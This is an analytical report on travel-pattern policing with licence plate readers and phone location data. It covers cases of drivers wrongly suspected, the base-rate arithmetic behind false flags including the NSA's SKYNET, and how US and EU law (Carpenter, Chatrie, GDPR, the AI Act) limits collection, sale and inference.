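None of the accounts of Webloc, OS Investigate or the Border Patrol's algorithm gives a measured error rate. For Webloc, a useful rate would be the share of phones for which the heat map shows the correct home address. For a pattern search, it would be the share of flagged people who were involved in a crime. A police force could make a rough estimate of this from its own records by counting flags, stops and finds, if officers also recorded the searches that found nothing. The Border Patrol's published figures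 do not allow even a rough estimate. Tau and Burke report that nobody outside the agency knows how many people have been caught up in its programme.

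## Cases of people stopped, and the arithmetic of false suspicion

Most of what outsiders know about the results of travel-pattern policing comes from a few people who learned why the police were interested in them. Their cases show how police can draw mistaken suspicions from accurate location data. Estimating how often this happens requires figures that the agencies have not released.

### An overnight trip to Carrizo Springs

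On 16 March 2022 Alek Schott, who sells oilfield supplies, was driving home to Houston when Deputy Joel Babb of the Bexar County Sheriff's Office stopped his truck near San Antonio. Babb told Schott that he had drifted out of his lane, but the Border Patrol had asked for the stop. According to court records that Tau and Burke reviewed, federal agents knew that Schott had driven from Houston to Carrizo Springs and stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border. They also knew that he had met a female colleague there in the morning and gone with her to a business meeting.

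The agents correctly identified the route, the hotel and the companion but misjudged the purpose of the trip. The extra detail did not help them, because a salesman is at least as likely as a smuggler to stay in a hotel and meet a colleague.

Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on body-camera footage and Schott's legal complaint. Babb questioned Schott in the patrol car for ten minutes, then explained that his unit looked for smuggling and did not write traffic tickets. Schott refused to let him search the truck. Another officer led a dog around it and gestured upwards, the dog put its paws on the vehicle, and the officer recorded this as an alert for drugs. Deputies searched for 40 minutes and found nothing. The whole stop took more than an hour. According to Stanley's ACLU article *Police Are Increasingly Pulling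 People Over* (2026), Schott's dashcam showed that he had stayed in his lane, and the deputy later admitted that the claim that he had left it was false.

The Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm, sued the county and three of its officers on behalf of Schott in 2023. Its *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* alleges that the county had a policy of using traffic stops to search drivers without any reason to suspect them. On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable, a result the firm announced in *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026). *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation never happened and that a county policy or custom led to the stop. Surveillance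 was not the main issue, and the jury did not have to decide how reliable travel patterns are as a sign of smuggling.

It is also unclear whether software or a person first picked out Schott's trip. Reason attributes this to AI-powered license plate readers, but Tau and Burke report only that federal agents had observed the trip. The case is firm evidence of a mistaken inference from movement data, but weaker evidence that an algorithm made it.

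### Other mistaken suspicions

In February 2025 Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving south to Brownsville, Texas, for a company that carries furniture, clothing and other belongings to families in Mexico. A police officer in Kingsville stopped him for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Border Patrol had requested the stop, saying that the pickup and trailer might contain contraband. Police used plate-reader data to question him about his route. He agreed to a search, which found no contraband.

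The search did not confirm the original suspicion, but the officer arrested him anyway, on suspicion of money laundering and organised criminal activity, because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer told Tau and Burke that the money came from customers, who usually pay in cash, though Stanley describes it as the driver's own. The cash fitted the innocent explanation as well as it fitted the new suspicion. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the cash, the pickup and the trailer. The employer estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees.

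Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties from northern Virginia, was on a road trip in September 2025. By her account, an officer stopped her after she left New Orleans for Florida and said she had been in the left lane too long. He asked for proof that she had been in New Orleans, and relaxed when she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. He then said he was with the FBI and that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". He invited her into his car to see a map of where cameras had photographed her plate.

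Knowles also remembers him saying he had doubted her story because his system showed no sightings in New Orleans. Such missing data is weak evidence of a lie. Suppose the officer was 95% sure she was telling the truth, and that one in five cars visiting the city passes no camera on his network. The lack of sightings should then have lowered his confidence only to about 79%.

Her account is the only evidence of what happened. Greenwood (2026) retells it in the Newsweek article *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* but adds no other witness. Stanley speculates that the stop may have been part of the Border Patrol's programme.

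Zachary McCoy came under suspicion because of a geofence query. NBC News reported in March 2020 that he used a fitness app to record his bicycle rides around his neighbourhood in Gainesville, Florida. On one ride he passed the same house three times within an hour. A burglar robbed the house that day, and the police asked Google for data on phones that had been nearby. In January 2020 Google emailed McCoy to say that the police wanted information about his account and that he had seven days to object in court. His parents helped him pay for a lawyer, who challenged the warrant. The authorities withdrew it and never charged him.

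Someone who passes a house three times could be planning to break in or cycling laps for exercise. Repetition usually strengthens an inference about purpose, but here all three passes had the same harmless cause, so the second and third added little evidence of a planned break-in.

In February 2026 a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread a plate, and officers detained a couple at gunpoint with their six-week-old baby in the back of the car, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026). The officers discovered the mistake within minutes, since anyone can compare a plate with a photograph. A driver accused of a suspicious travel pattern can't clear things up so easily, because the car really did make those trips.

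### A correct flag in Westchester County

David Zayas's case shows that a flagged route can lead police to a real trafficker. In March 2022 police in Westchester County, New York, stopped him on the Hutchinson River Parkway because he had repeatedly driven routes typical of drug traffickers. They found 112 grams of crack cocaine, $34,000 in cash and a handgun (DeMattia, 2023, *AI Traffic Surveillance Can Link Your Driving Patterns to Criminal Behavior*). Forbes, which broke the story, reported that the car had made nine trips from Massachusetts to parts of New York in less than a year, with short stays, and that Zayas pleaded guilty to a drug trafficking charge.

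Nine similar trips are much better evidence than Schott's single overnight stay, but someone visiting a parent in hospital could also make nine short trips. Zayas's lawyer, Ben Gold, argued that a search based on driving routes was unlawful, and called the system "dragnet surveillance". Schneier (2023) notes in *Applying AI to License Plate Surveillance* that Gold learned through a records request that the county's 480 cameras scanned more than 16 million plates a week. The search that picked out Zayas covered 1.6 billion records from two years, according to the Forbes passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI Watches Millions of Cars and Tells Cops*.

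One correct flag says little about the success rate, because even a poor system will find some traffickers among that many records.

### Eighty correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones

Suppose a system examines 1,000,000 vehicles, 100 of which are being used to traffic drugs or people. It flags 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false positive rate). These numbers are invented, since nobody has published real ones.

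The system flags 80 of the 100 traffickers and 9,999 (1%) of the other 999,900 vehicles. Of these 10,079 flags, 80 are correct, a precision of about 0.8%. More than 99% of flagged drivers are therefore innocent, even though the system correctly classifies 99% of innocent drivers and 80% of traffickers.

Bayes' rule is easier to apply here in terms of odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (detection rate / false positive rate)

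The odds that a vehicle is being used for trafficking start at 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by 80, because vehicles used for trafficking are flagged 80% of the time and other vehicles 1% of the time. The odds are then 80 to 9,999, or about 1 to 125. The flag is strong evidence by most standards, but the starting odds are so low that the driver is still very probably innocent.

For half of the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only 80 vehicles, a false positive rate of about 0.008%. Even if it caught all 100 traffickers, its precision would still be only 1% at the original 1% false positive rate.

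| Who is examined | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 vehicles, 100 trafficking | 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| The same | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| The same | 0.008% | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 5,000 vehicles, 40 trafficking | 1% | 32 | 50 | 39% |
| 200 vehicles, 1 trafficking | 1% | 0.8 on average | 2 | 29% |

The last two rows show the effect of better starting odds. The 5,000 vehicles might be those linked to addresses already under investigation. The 200 might be the white vans that passed a checkpoint on the afternoon when a reliable informant said one of them would be carrying drugs. The software is the same as in the first row, but its flags are far more often correct because other evidence has already excluded most innocent drivers. However, a narrower search misses the traffickers outside the group, who make up 60 of the original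 100 in the fourth row.

Police have to narrow the group using information that the software does not use, because the same evidence can count only once. If they pick out 5,000 cars because they made short trips to the border, and the software also looks for short trips, it will flag far more than 1% of the innocent drivers in that group. If it flagged 30% of them, it would produce 1,488 wrong flags, and precision would fall from 39% to about 2%.

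Even 1% may be optimistic for some of the patterns that police have found suspicious. Stanley describes officers who targeted a Wisconsin man in April 2025 because he drove back and forth to Michigan, where marijuana is legal. In another case, border officers questioned a Californian grandmother about how much time she spent at casinos. Many people have relatives in the next state or visit the same casino every week.

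Precision also depends on which offences count. Greenwood reports the ACLU's claim that fewer than 1% of the vehicles plate readers scan are associated with any crime or wrongdoing. If the share were exactly 1%, and the system detected all wrongdoing as well as it detects trafficking in the example, about 45% of its flags would be correct. An agency could therefore improve its apparent success rate by counting minor offences, even if it caught no more traffickers.

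### What the conflicting success rates require

Two former officials gave Tau and Burke conflicting accounts of the Border Patrol's programme. One reported an 85% success rate, and the other knew of no seizures based only on plate patterns.

With the example's base rate and detection rate, a precision of 85% allows only 14 wrong flags among a million vehicles, a false positive rate of about 0.0014%. A rule based on short trips or odd routes is very unlikely to be that selective, so the agent probably relied on other information too.

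The other official's experience is what you would expect from a weak system in a small sample. If a sector searched 50 cars on the pattern alone, the chance of finding nothing in any of them would be about two in three at 0.8% precision, and about 0.5% at 10% precision. But nobody has said how many cars the sector actually searched.

A third figure comes from the Schott stop, where Babb told Schott after the search that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers take this to mean that the sheriff's deputies find nothing in most of their searches. It may have been a loose remark to calm an angry driver. According to the complaint, as quoted in Reason, Babb had just reassured Schott that he had done his best to put everything back. Babb did not answer AP's questions about the case. Even if the lawyers are right, the remark covers the unit's searches in general, including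 any that began without a federal tip.

If 1 in 10,000 vehicles carried something officers were looking for, searches that succeeded one time in ten would be a thousand times better than searching at random, but officers would still search nine innocent drivers for each find.

According to Greenwood, Flock says its technology supported more than a million criminal investigations and incidents in 2025. Neither that total nor the company's collection of solved cases shows how often pattern searches succeed.

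### SKYNET's false alarms

The US National Security Agency (NSA) did estimate false positive rates for a similar task. In May 2015 The Intercept published leaked NSA slides about SKYNET, a program for finding al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan. The software compared each phone's travel and calling habits with those of a few known couriers. When its threshold was set to miss half of the known couriers, one version wrongly flagged 0.18% of other phones. A version trained on more examples wrongly flagged 0.008%, the same rate that gives 50% precision in the vehicle example.

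With false-positive rates of 0.18% and 0.008%, the two versions of the software would wrongly flag about 99,000 and 4,400 of the 55 million phones. Ars Technica's widely quoted 2016 estimate of 15,000 wrongly flagged people came from applying the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population, many of whom were not in the data. The number of couriers isn't in the slides. If there were 1,000 and each version found half, about 10% of the phones flagged by the better version would belong to couriers, compared with about 0.5% for the other.

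These rates are uncertain. According to Ars Technica, the NSA tested the software on seven known couriers and a random sample of 100,000 phones. Eight phones make up 0.008% of that sample. Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights data, told Ars Technica that there were too few known couriers to train and test the model properly.

One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the highest-scoring person who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he denied. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and a reporter who meets militants will travel much as their couriers do. The software may have correctly recognised a pattern of contact with al-Qaeda, but the pattern could not show the reason for it.

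People still disagree about what the program was for. Ars Technica's headline suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people, since the United States was carrying out drone strikes in Pakistan at the time. Martin Robbins objected in The Guardian that the slides did not support this. They describe a search for couriers, whom an intelligence agency might prefer to follow, and they don't connect any score to a strike. The slides are good evidence that the NSA ranked people by how much their movements resembled a courier's, and of how many false alarms such a ranking could produce, but not that the ranking led to deaths.

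### How pretextual stops hide the failures

In a pretextual stop, an officer uses a minor traffic offence as the official reason for stopping a driver the police want to investigate for something else. Babb said in a deposition that the Texas traffic code contains "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". Officers call a stop prompted by a federal tip a "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stop. Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* reports that the real reason often stays secret, even from the courts.

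The practice also distorts the statistics. If the officer finds nothing, the file shows a warning for drifting out of a lane, and anyone who later counts the county's stops will count a lane offence. The driver has no reason to suspect that a plate reader was involved, and so no reason to complain about it. Babb testified that in reports of such stops he typically writes "subsequent to prior knowledge", which doesn't identify who sent the tip or what it was based on. He had also deleted the group chat he used to exchange information with federal agents, though Schott's lawyers recovered part of it. In another set of chats, which Tau and Burke obtained, someone had switched on disappearing messages.

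If the officer finds drugs, there may be an arrest report, a prosecution and a defence lawyer who asks why the police stopped the car. Court files therefore record a larger share of the successes than of the failures. Lawsuits have the opposite bias because people sue over the failures, though only a few have the evidence to win. Schott had a dashcam and a law firm willing to represent him for years. He guesses that for every person like him there are a thousand who never take action. Stanley cites the Institute for Justice's claim that the county treated thousands of other drivers the same way. If that is right, the figure indicates the scale of the county's traffic stops but not the number of false flags, because the share of those stops that began with a travel pattern is unknown.

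Counting arrests would not solve the problem either, because the police arrested Gutierrez Lugo and his stop would count as a success. It would also count as a success if stops were judged by the cash seized, at least until prosecutors gave up trying to keep the money.

### Records that would allow a measurement

To measure precision, an agency would need to number each flag when the software or an agent creates it, and use that number in every later record. Each flag's record would include the pattern, any other information the police had, whether they stopped the car, what they searched for and what they found. It would stay open until prosecutors dropped the case or a court decided it. The agency would also keep flags that led to no stop, because otherwise an agent who stopped only the most promising cars would make the software look better than it is.

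If police searched just 300 randomly chosen flagged cars and found no drugs, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of flagged cars carried them. To learn whether the pattern helped find drugs, police could compare flagged cars with others stopped on the same road for the same traffic offences, because officers who search enough cars will find drugs in some of them even without it.

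The number of missed traffickers is harder to measure, because measuring it requires searching vehicles the software did not flag. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random search of 10,000 vehicles would find one trafficker on average.

Estimating the false positive rate is much easier and doesn't require stopping anyone. Nearly all drivers are innocent, so the rate is almost the same as the share of all vehicles that the system flags. In the million-vehicle example, that share is 10,079 in a million, or 1.008%, and the actual false positive rate is 1%. The Border Patrol could publish how many different vehicles its cameras record in a year and how many of them its software flags, without revealing where the cameras are or what counts as a suspicious route. Those totals would also limit what anyone could claim from individual success stories. If the software flags 10,000 vehicles and no more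 than 100 traffickers use the roads the cameras cover, at least 9,900 of the flags are wrong.

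## What existing law restricts

Most privacy law restricts collecting, selling or obtaining a record of someone's movements, or the decisions later made about that person, and does not mention inference. The law can therefore strongly protect the office worker's stop at the hospital from one buyer or agency and barely protect it from another.

### Collection

Congress has never passed a general privacy law, so the FTC relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. A misleading consent screen, for example, is deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, people cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. This is why the first Kochava ruling depended on the question of injury.

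Some states also regulate precise location data. Virginia and Connecticut require consent before a company processes it, and California lets people limit how a company uses it. California counts data as precise if it locates a person within a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet or less, while many other states use 1,750 feet. Verve's advertising code presumably blurs positions as much as it does because of California's figure. But a circle of that size covers about one square kilometre, and phone-mast records that coarse can still single people out, so a trace can be unique to one person and fall outside these rules.

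The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any data about an identifiable person and lists location data as a possible identifier. Under Recital 26, part of the law's explanatory preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling them out. Cost, time and available technology help determine which means are reasonably likely, so cheap identification by software agents makes it harder to treat a file without names as anonymous.

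Whether a file counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to link them to people. The GDPR might therefore not apply to a transport planner with a coded file, even though it applies to the phone company that holds the key.

A company covered by the GDPR needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use people's movement data, and it generally cannot reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. A separate EU directive requires consent before software reads information from a phone, unless the user has asked for a service that strictly needs that information.

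### Sale

The FTC's orders against location companies mainly restrict what the companies can sell. InMarket may no longer sell or license precise location data, or offer products that sort people by their visits to sensitive places. X-Mode may not sell or share data about such places. Gravy and Venntel may not sell, disclose or use that data, with limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Mobilewalla may not keep data from advertising auctions except to take part in the auction. For five years, General Motors may not give drivers' location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies.

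Each order binds only the company it names. Other brokers can learn from it what the FTC considers unlawful, but the FTC would have to bring a new case to stop them. The lists of sensitive places, which include medical facilities and places of worship, protect information about why someone made a stop better than they protect that person's identity. A broker can delete every hospital visit and still hold the home and workplace locations that together single someone out.

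Maryland and Oregon ban the sale of precise location data, even with consent. A ban on sale may still let a company use the data itself, for example by building an audience category and charging advertisers to show ads to that audience in its own apps. Washington State restricts private companies from drawing geofences around health care facilities, and California limits the collection and sharing of locations related to abortion services, according to *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (Lopez, 2026). A 2024 federal law bars data brokers from passing Americans' precise locations to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

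Phone companies have a stricter duty under the Communications Act, which requires them to protect customers' location data. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the largest American carriers a total of nearly $200 million for selling access to customers' locations without proper safeguards. The carriers argued that the Constitution entitled them to a jury trial, and lower courts split on the question. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the fines addressed how the FCC can punish carriers, not whether they must protect the data.

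### Government demands for phone records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A search for evidence of a crime normally requires a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause and the warrant describes precisely what officers may search. These rules apply only if obtaining the data counts as a search.

Two older rules suggested that obtaining location records was not a search. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business, such as the cheques they pass through a bank. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads, so police could follow a car using a radio beeper.

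*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited both rules. Police investigating shop robberies had obtained Timothy Carpenter's phone-mast records without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, because they reveal so much about a person's life and because nobody can carry a working phone without creating them. It left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

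In *Chatrie v. United States*, police obtained only two hours of Okello Chatrie's Location History from Google. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that obtaining this data was also a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion for five of the six justices in the majority.

The government had argued that two hours of movements reveal little, since a stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went. The government was right about the limits of inference, which also apply to the hospital lunch. But Kagan answered that people reasonably expect even one trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic to stay private. Officers can also choose the two most useful hours from a record of everything the person did. Whether they have carried out a search cannot depend on what they find, because they don't know that beforehand. The Constitution therefore protects the record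 whether or not anyone can draw a reliable conclusion from it.

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, which only about a third of Google's account holders had done. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, and warned some that their phones would not "work correctly" without it, but did not say in that prompt how often it would record their location. She also rejected the idea that people give up privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

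Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that police had carried out a search, but for a different reason. He considered the Location History Chatrie's property, much like a diary left in someone else's care. Google called it the user's information in its terms, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined in part by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. He objected that the ruling would not help Chatrie, because the police had relied on a warrant in good faith, and that it concerned a procedure Google had since made impossible by moving the data to users' phones. On the main question, he emphasised that the data covered only two hours, that the geofence centred on a credit union and that Chatrie had opted in. Barrett wrote separately that she accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily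 disclosed.

Alito also asked why location records should get more protection than bank records, which can show donations and visits to clinics. This is the dissent's best point, because a card payment to a clinic is better evidence of why someone went there than coordinates are, yet the Fourth Amendment still does not require a warrant for the payment record. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* concludes that the third-party doctrine survives but covers less and less of what people do on their phones.

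### What the lower courts have to decide

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid at each of its three steps. The last two steps depended on inference because officers narrowed the list themselves, with very little guidance from the warrant on how to choose.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held those two steps unconstitutional. Officers first asked for further data and account details for all 19 phones, and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. Three of the nine had travelled to or from sensitive places, including homes, a school and a hospital. If lower courts adopt Jackson's view, police would have to explain to a judge why one phone's movements look more suspicious than another's.

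If the robber's phone was among the 19, then without other evidence each phone had about a 5% chance of being the robber's, rising to 11% with nine phones and 33% with three. According to Lopez, two of the three people finally named apparently had nothing to do with the crime. Probable cause requires a "fair probability" of finding evidence in the place searched, so whether that standard was met depends largely on whether the place was Google's database or each customer's record. The database very probably contained evidence of the robbery, but any one customer's record probably did not.

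The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2024) had already held that geofence warrants are unconstitutional, at least as police used them in the case before it. It still let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the same exception will almost certainly preserve Chatrie's conviction, and it is not yet known whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all.

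Lopez expects judges to weaken the protection over time because they usually consider it when a defendant asks them to exclude evidence. By then the search has already found something, and judges may consider only the defendant's privacy, not that of the other people whose data police obtained. Google considered requests before anyone knew what the search would find. It objected to 3,000 warrants that judges had signed, saying they were too broad, and police did not pursue 2,500 of them.

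*Chatrie* also matters for other companies. Starbucks, for example, collects precise locations through its app and could receive the same kind of demand, according to NC Criminal Law. In August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi relied on *Chatrie* in ruling that tower dumps, which list every phone connected to a mast during a given period, are unconstitutional general warrants. Police can still get location data without a warrant in a genuine emergency, such as the search for a missing hiker.

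### Government purchases

Police compelled Google to hand over Chatrie's data. The Supreme Court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar data from a broker, as US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the police in Tucson have done.

Supporters of allowing purchases argue that the police compel nobody and buy only what any other customer could. In 1985 the Court held that an officer who bought magazines in an adult bookshop had neither searched nor seized anything. Agencies can also argue that users gave the apps permission to collect their locations. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data.

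Opponents reply that the bookseller was selling its own magazines, whereas a broker sells a record of someone else's movements. They argue that this person should not lose their expectation of privacy because a company accepts payment. *Chatrie* supports their argument because the Court held that ordinary phone use is not a voluntary disclosure that companies can freely pass on to the government. Sharing location with an advertising SDK through a speedometer app seems even less voluntary than sharing it through Location History.

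But not all of the Court's reasons apply to data bought from brokers. Kagan relied partly on people's use of Location History as a personal journal, whereas few phone owners have ever seen the trace that a broker holds under their advertising ID. Gorsuch's argument depended on rights in Google's contract that a broker may never have offered. Broker data are also often much less precise. Still, a broker's file lets police look back at anyone's movements with little effort, one of the Court's main concerns in both cases. Opponents of warrantless purchases seem to have the better argument about precise, long-running traces, but the Court could reasonably distinguish buying data from compelling disclosure.

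The question also rarely reaches a judge, because defendants seldom learn that police used purchased data.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill in Congress, would limit government purchases of data that police would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not. The current version is Title II of Senate Bill 4082, which has support from both parties and was still pending in August 2026, according to Lopez. If it has not become law when the new Congress begins in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Montana passed its own restriction on government purchases in 2025. Utah generally requires a warrant for geofence data, but that rule governs demands for data and may not cover purchases.

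### Licence plate readers

Courts have mostly held that police need no warrant to search plate-reader records, because the cameras photograph cars on public roads and miss most of each journey. The judge in the Norfolk case ruled this way in January 2026, five months before *Chatrie*, and the plaintiffs have appealed. A federal district court also ruled that using Flock cameras is not a search, as Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) reported in September.

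On 1 October 2026 Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, ruled the other way. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) describes how a deputy saw Melisa Kyle's car change lanes without signalling, noticed its California plate and searched Flock's national database. The database returned more than 50 sightings from several states over a month. The deputy stopped Kyle, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Hill excluded the evidence. As Kagan wrote in *Chatrie*, a search does not become legal because of what it finds, so it did not matter that the deputy's suspicion had turned out to be correct.

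Kyle's car appeared less than twice a day on average, less often than either plaintiff's car in Norfolk, so the amount of data does not explain why the two judges disagreed. Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie* and was most concerned that police could look back at anyone's movements for any purpose.

In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected Hill's reasoning in the case of a man accused of transporting a minor across state lines for sexual activity. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis described the records as snapshots of a car on a public road and refused to speculate about what Flock's network might become. Neither ruling binds other courts.

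*Chatrie* supports both sides. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* points out that the decision never mentions plate readers, and Kagan distinguished the 1983 beeper case partly because it involved only public roads. People carry phones indoors, unlike cars. But she also wrote that police need not collect a certain amount of information before the Fourth Amendment applies. *Carpenter* had also built on an earlier case in which five justices thought that long-term GPS tracking of a car invaded its driver's privacy, even on public roads.

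*Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) argues that recent federal and state decisions indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) says such challenges are unlikely to succeed. For now, a driver's protection depends on which judge hears the case. Even under Hill's ruling, police could still check a plate against a list of stolen cars, because her objection was to searching a month of someone's movements.

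### Inference

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the Court considered how police obtained location data. Once police have lawfully obtained the data, the Fourth Amendment places few limits on what they may infer from it.

California's privacy law treats an inference as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile, so people can ask to see it. Under regulations that took effect in January 2026, a business must also carry out a risk assessment before it uses automated processing to infer, from someone's presence at a sensitive place, certain traits, including health, economic situation, interests, behaviour and movements. Sensitive places include hospitals, pharmacies, shelters, schools, union offices and places of worship. This requirement does not apply if the business uses the data solely to deliver goods or provide transport to someone there.

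Under this rule, a broker that used the office worker's lunchtime stop to label her as a likely patient would have to weigh the risks to her privacy against the benefits. The rule does not ban the label or require her consent to it. Businesses that were already making such inferences have until the end of 2027 to complete their assessments. The rules do not apply to the police.

European law restricts sensitive inferences more directly. The GDPR generally forbids processing data that reveal someone's health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation or certain other traits, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In August 2022, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials' declarations of private interests were published online, including the name of a spouse or partner (case C-184/20). The Court held that the same protection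 covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, as a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation.

By the same reasoning, regular visits to a mosque or a cancer clinic can be sensitive data even if the file contains only coordinates. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so it would cover the broker's "patient" label even if she had only gone to the hospital for lunch.

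It is less clear how closely a location trace must be linked to someone's health or religion before the strictest rules apply. Nearly everyone passes a clinic or a church at some point, so treating every such trace as health or religious data would bring ordinary navigation under those rules. But if the rules applied only after a company had inferred a person's health or religion, it could keep the raw coordinates under weaker rules and label them later.

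### Decisions about a person

An American police officer needs reasonable suspicion of a crime to stop a driver, and a travel pattern can contribute to it. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a Border Patrol stop based on several facts, including the driver's use of a back road that smugglers took to avoid a checkpoint. The Court told judges to consider all the facts together, even if each had an innocent explanation. It did not require the government to show how often drivers who fit that pattern are smuggling.

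Officers often do not need the pattern to justify the stop. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Court held that a real traffic offence justifies a stop, whatever the officer's motive. This is why Alek Schott's dashcam mattered so much. If he had drifted out of his lane, the deputy could have stopped him lawfully, however weak the inference about his overnight trip. The deputy would still have needed a separate reason to search the truck or prolong the stop.

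When a company uses a consumer report to make someone a worse offer of credit, insurance or work, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives that person the right to be told and to dispute mistakes in the report. Many data brokers say their products are not consumer reports. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed bringing more brokers under the law in 2024 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

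California's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that use software in place of human judgement for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. Businesses must tell people before using the software, explain decisions on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. Advertising does not count as a significant decision, and insurance is not on the list. The rules also do not apply if a person who understands the software's output reviews it and has the authority to change the decision.

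The GDPR similarly restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or comparably serious effects. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A separate directive covers the police and sets its own limits on fully automated decisions.

Among existing laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to restricting the inference of criminal intent. Since February 2025 it has banned using AI to assess or predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, the risk that a person will commit a crime. Profiling includes automated analysis of someone's behaviour, location or movements. A system that marked a driver as a likely smuggler just because they made regular short trips to a border town would probably break the rule.

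But the ban does not apply when AI supports a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. If a driver had repeatedly visited a house where police had found drugs, software could help an officer assess that driver. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines also treat predictions about places as generally outside the ban, and the Act's preamble excludes customs tools that use known trafficking routes to predict where drugs are likely to be. The distinction between predictions about places and about people is hard to apply to traffic, because predicting which car contains drugs casts suspicion on its driver.

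Under the EU's AI Act, police systems that assess people partly by profiling can still count as high-risk and must then meet requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and EU lawmakers negotiated in 2026 would delay those requirements from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not weaken the crime-prediction ban. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence service's systems could be exempt from both the ban and the high-risk requirements.

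The table applies these rules to the four inferences from the office worker's trace.

| Inference | US police and agencies | US companies | European Union | What is left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next destination | Warrant to demand phone locations; courts disagree about plate readers | Consent or limits on use of precise location in some states | GDPR covers the trace and the prediction | In the US, most predictions from data already lawfully held; purchases by agencies remain undecided |
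| Purpose of a stop | Same limits on getting the data, few on interpreting it | FTC orders on sensitive places; risk assessments in California | Extra protection if the purpose reveals health, religion or another sensitive trait | In the US, stops at places on no list, and brokers under no order |
| Wrongdoing | Reasonable suspicion for a stop, or any real traffic offence | Right to dispute errors in consumer reports | Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling | In the US, weak flags followed by a valid traffic stop; in the EU, flags backed by other facts, and national security |
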